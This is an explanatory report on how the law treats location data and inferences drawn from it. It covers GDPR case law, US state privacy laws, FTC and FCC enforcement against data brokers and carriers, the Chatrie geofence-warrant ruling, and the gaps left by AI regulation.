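In a 2017 case about an examiner's comments on an exam script, the Court of Justice ruled that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data. A broker's label describing Mara as a likely patient would therefore be her personal data even if it were wrong. If she knew which broker held the label, she could ask for a copy and have it corrected.

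The GDPR bars organizations from processing sensitive data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, without a special justification such as explicit consent. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection can extend to ordinary facts from which someone could deduce a sensitive one. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. They included the name of a spouse or partner, which can reveal a person's sexual orientation, so the court held that publishing these names counts as processing sensitive data.

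The court extended this reasoning in 2023, when it held in a case about Meta that records of visits to certain websites and apps can be sensitive even if what they suggest about the user is wrong and the company did not intend to infer it. In 2024, it held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data even if it is only probable that the medicines are for the customer.

None of these cases concerned a location trace, but their reasoning applies well to one. If a phone stops at a clinic every Tuesday, its owner is probably a patient, and the 2024 ruling does not require certainty. But almost any long trace includes a clinic, a church or a party office. If every such trace were sensitive data, a map app might need explicit consent just to store a route. Courts will probably have to distinguish between passing a clinic and visiting it repeatedly.

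In the United States, legal protection varies by state. California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see these inferences even if the company drew them from public sources. Under Colorado's rules, using precise positions to infer that someone visited a mosque, and from that their religion, produces a "sensitive data inference". Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning. It also covers precise locations that could reasonably indicate an attempt to obtain health care.

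These laws were written mainly for phone positions, and they fit photos and posts less well. Virginia's definition of precise geolocation data, which several states have copied in some form, excludes the content of communications. If a vision-language model works out a user's street from a picture she sent to a friend, a company could argue that the picture was the content of a communication and the street is therefore not protected location data. California's definition covers data "derived from a device", which might include a photo taken on a phone but is harder to apply to a scan of an old print.

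### May companies sell it?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices because it has no specific power over location data. In December 2024, it announced settlements with two brokers, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla. It alleged that Gravy and its subsidiary Venntel had sold location data without checking that users had consented, and had sold inferences about people's health decisions, political activities and religious views. The order bars Gravy and Venntel from selling or using data about visits to sensitive places, such as medical facilities, places of worship, shelters and military sites, with limited exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

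The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla kept data from ad auctions it had not won, and that between 2018 and 2020 it collected more than 500 million advertising IDs paired with precise locations. Mobilewalla may no longer collect data from ad auctions for any purpose other than bidding. In January 2026, the FTC finalized an order against General Motors. It said the company had recorded drivers' locations as often as every three seconds and sold location and driving data that insurers used in setting prices. The order bars General Motors from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

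These orders address practices that consent notices failed to prevent, but each binds only the company it names. Another bidder could collect the same auction data until the FTC brings a case against it. The agency also usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, so the main financial threat is the penalty for breaking an existing order.

The Communications Act sets a stricter rule for phone carriers, requiring them to protect customers' information. AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile sold access to customers' locations to middlemen, who resold it. The Record reports that, according to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), each carrier tried to pass the duty of obtaining consent to the companies that received the data. In 2024, the FCC fined T-Mobile about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million.

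The carriers paid and then argued that only a jury could impose such penalties. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by 8 votes to 1 in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), decided on June 4. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Court did so because the fines are not binding. A carrier may refuse to pay, and the government can then collect only by suing within five years and proving its case to a jury from the beginning. No interest accrues in the meantime, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against the carrier in other proceedings.

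The ruling therefore preserves the fines, but carriers can now see how to resist future ones. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may decline to pay, and enforcement would then depend on the priorities of the Department of Justice. Some carriers may still prefer to settle to avoid a lawsuit and damage to their reputation. T-Mobile (2026) has since asked the Supreme Court to consider whether the law protects only the location of calls, and not other information about a phone's location. If so, most of a phone's trace would lose this protection, because a phone contacts cell towers even when nobody is calling. Either way, the Communications Act does not cover weather apps.

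States have begun to restrict sales of location data directly. *Privacy on the Map (Part 2)* (Alajaji, 2026), an August 2026 review for EFF, lists Connecticut, Maryland, New Jersey, Oregon and Virginia as states with new restraints on the location trade. Maryland's law, passed in 2024, bans the sale of sensitive data, including locations precise to within 1,750 feet (533 meters). Oregon has banned the sale of equally precise location data since January 2026. Both bans apply even if the user has agreed to the sale.

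Only the state attorney general can enforce the Maryland and Oregon privacy laws, so a resident whose location a broker sold must rely on that office to take up the case. Washington's health data law bans some uses of virtual boundaries around health care facilities, such as tracking visitors or sending them ads, and it lets individuals sue. Private lawsuits allow more people to enforce a law, though businesses object that they also encourage claims over technical mistakes.

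The distance limits leave another gap because they cover the precision of each point but not what many points reveal together. A company that rounds positions to two decimal places, as Verve's advertising kit does, may fall outside a 1,750-foot rule.

### May the police have it?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court established in the 1970s, people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, such as bank records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to apply the doctrine to seven days or more of cell tower records, but left shorter periods undecided.

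The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) arose from the May 2019 robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police had no suspect, but witnesses and cameras showed that the robber had seemed to be talking on a phone. Police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to disclose which phones were inside a given area at a given time. Google could comply because its Location History service recorded users' positions about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 meters. Google received its first such warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

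| Step | What Google disclosed | Period | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions within 150 meters of the credit union, without names | 4:20 to 5:20 p.m. | 19 |
| 2 | Positions anywhere, without names | 3:50 to 5:50 p.m. | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | – | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, who had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential area afterward. He later pleaded guilty.

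Removing the names at the second step gave the other users little protection. Two hours of readings at two-minute intervals amount to about 60 positions per person. For three of the nine users, these positions showed trips to or from places that included homes, a school and a hospital. The re-identification tests show that a home address is often enough to find a name without asking Google.

On June 29, 2026, the court held by 6 votes to 3 that obtaining this data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six. She reasoned that Location History is more revealing than the tower records in *Carpenter* because it logs a position about 720 times a day, compared with an average of 101 for those records, and can show which floor of a building a phone is on. Police can also use it to look back at anyone's movements without having chosen a suspect in advance, and users consult the record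 themselves, much like a private journal.

The government argued that two hours of data reveals little about a person. Kagan answered that a single visit to a psychiatrist or a defense lawyer is already private, and that police can choose which two hours to look at. She added that whether something is a search cannot depend on what it turns up. This last point is the stronger one, because police requesting a phone's data cannot know beforehand whether its owner went to a bank or a clinic.

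The government also said that Chatrie had shared his location voluntarily, since only about a third of Google account holders had turned the service on. The court noted that Google prompted users repeatedly and warned those with Android phones that their devices would not "work correctly" unless they turned it on. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location, or that the police might get the data. Nearly everything people do on a phone, including email and photo storage, also requires switching something on. Kagan concluded that people do not give up their rights by "doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

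Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but rejected the reasonable-expectation-of-privacy test. He treated the location record as Chatrie's property because Google's terms called it the user's information, and Chatrie could edit it, delete it and exclude others from it. In his view, Chatrie still owned the record after sharing it with Google, as a driver still owns a car after handing the keys to a valet.

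Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined in part by Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett. He argued that the robbery took place in public, that the data covered two hours instead of the week required by *Carpenter*, and that Chatrie had opted in and let Google use his location for advertising. The objection hardest for the majority to answer was that police can still get bank records without a warrant, even though a card payment can show that someone saw a psychiatrist at least as clearly as a phone's position does. Kagan answered for the majority that location records are more comprehensive and that people do not really choose to share them. This is a difference of degree that courts will test in future cases.

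Alito also called the decision pointless for Chatrie, because courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says he is probably right. Google has kept Location History on users' phones since July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. But other companies still hold precise location data. NC Criminal Law cites Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long it keeps the data.

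#### What *Chatrie* left open

The court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, which depends partly on whether police had probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) describes a strict view under which police would need probable cause to suspect everyone inside the boundary. This would rule out most geofence warrants. For example, if one of the 19 users near the credit union was the robber, the chance that any particular user was guilty was about 5 percent. Under a looser view, which Justice Brett Kavanaugh raised at the hearing, everyone present would count as a possible witness. This would make it easy to justify a warrant at a bank, but also one covering everyone at a protest where somebody broke a window.

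A second objection is that the officers chose whom to investigate further without returning to a judge. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have found the second and third steps unlawful for this reason. The officers had first asked for the additional data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. A warrant that required a judge's approval at each step would meet this objection but cause some delay.

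Lower courts had already disagreed about such warrants. Cushing (2026) reports that the federal appeals court covering Mississippi ruled against geofence warrants in 2024. In August 2026, a federal judge in that state upheld the rejection of four FBI applications for cell tower dumps, which list every phone that connected to a tower. Laperruque and Ringrose expect similar disputes over demands to identify everyone who typed a given search term or AI prompt, and over license plate readers and drones that follow people in public.

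The largest gap in protection is for data that the government buys. *Chatrie* was about a demand that Google had to obey, whereas a broker sells willingly. According to Resch, in *Surveillance for Sale*, Laperruque compares a purchase to paying a landlord for a key to a tenant's home. A government lawyer could reply that a landlord has no right to sell access, while the broker obtained its data under terms that allow a sale.

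Kagan's reasoning supports Laperruque. A user who turned on Location History at least knew that Google kept a record, while most people have never heard of the brokers that hold theirs. Gorsuch's reasoning is less helpful to people in brokers' files, because they have no account with the broker, cannot edit the data and were never promised that it belonged to them. But if the terms never validly gave the broker these people's data, his approach might still treat it as belonging to them. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the ruling does not settle what kind of consent makes location data truly shared.

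Laperruque and Ringrose report that ICE has also argued that buying data tied to advertising IDs instead of phone numbers avoids the constitutional problem. The evidence on re-identification weakens this argument, because the location data itself can be used to identify people.

Courts may not reach the question soon, because people rarely learn that an agency bought their data and so have nothing to challenge. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, reports that the US intelligence agencies published their first report on buying commercial data in September 2026, including figures on sensitive data. He wants Congress to require disclosure from federal law enforcement as well. The proposed Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would go further by barring agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House of Representatives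 passed a version in 2024, but the Senate did not.

### What rules on AI add

Few rules on AI mention location. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, including scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases and using biometric data to infer a person's religion or sexual orientation. The second ban doesn't cover inferring religion from a location trace, because a trace is not biometric data. The act also doesn't ban working out where a photo was taken.

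The AI Act applies to location data mainly through profiling. EU law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates a person, and its examples include predicting someone's "location or movements". The act classes systems that police use to profile people during criminal investigations as high-risk. Once the rules for such systems apply, they will require measures such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A model that predicts where a person will go next would probably be high-risk if police used it to find a suspect. It would not be high-risk in a map app, although the GDPR would still let users object to some kinds of profiling.

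California has the most specific rule. Since January 2026, its privacy regulations have required businesses to assess the risks before using automated processing to infer traits such as health, interests or movements from a person's presence in a sensitive location. Sensitive locations include clinics, pharmacies, shelters, union offices and places of worship. The rule covers these inferences regardless of the kind of model used. But a business that completes the assessment may generally go ahead, and the rule does not apply to government agencies.

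Neither approach deals well with a private person who uses a general-purpose model. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, so it may not cover a stalker who uploads a photo at home and tells nobody the answer. Publishing the address online would end the exemption. Stalking and harassment laws can apply, but usually only after the stalker has acted on the information. The model's developer is easier to regulate, but no provision in the AI Act or California's regulations specifically requires a chatbot to withhold a home's location. Privacy International finds gaps in accountability for these models and calls for a harmonized approach to assessing and reducing their risks.
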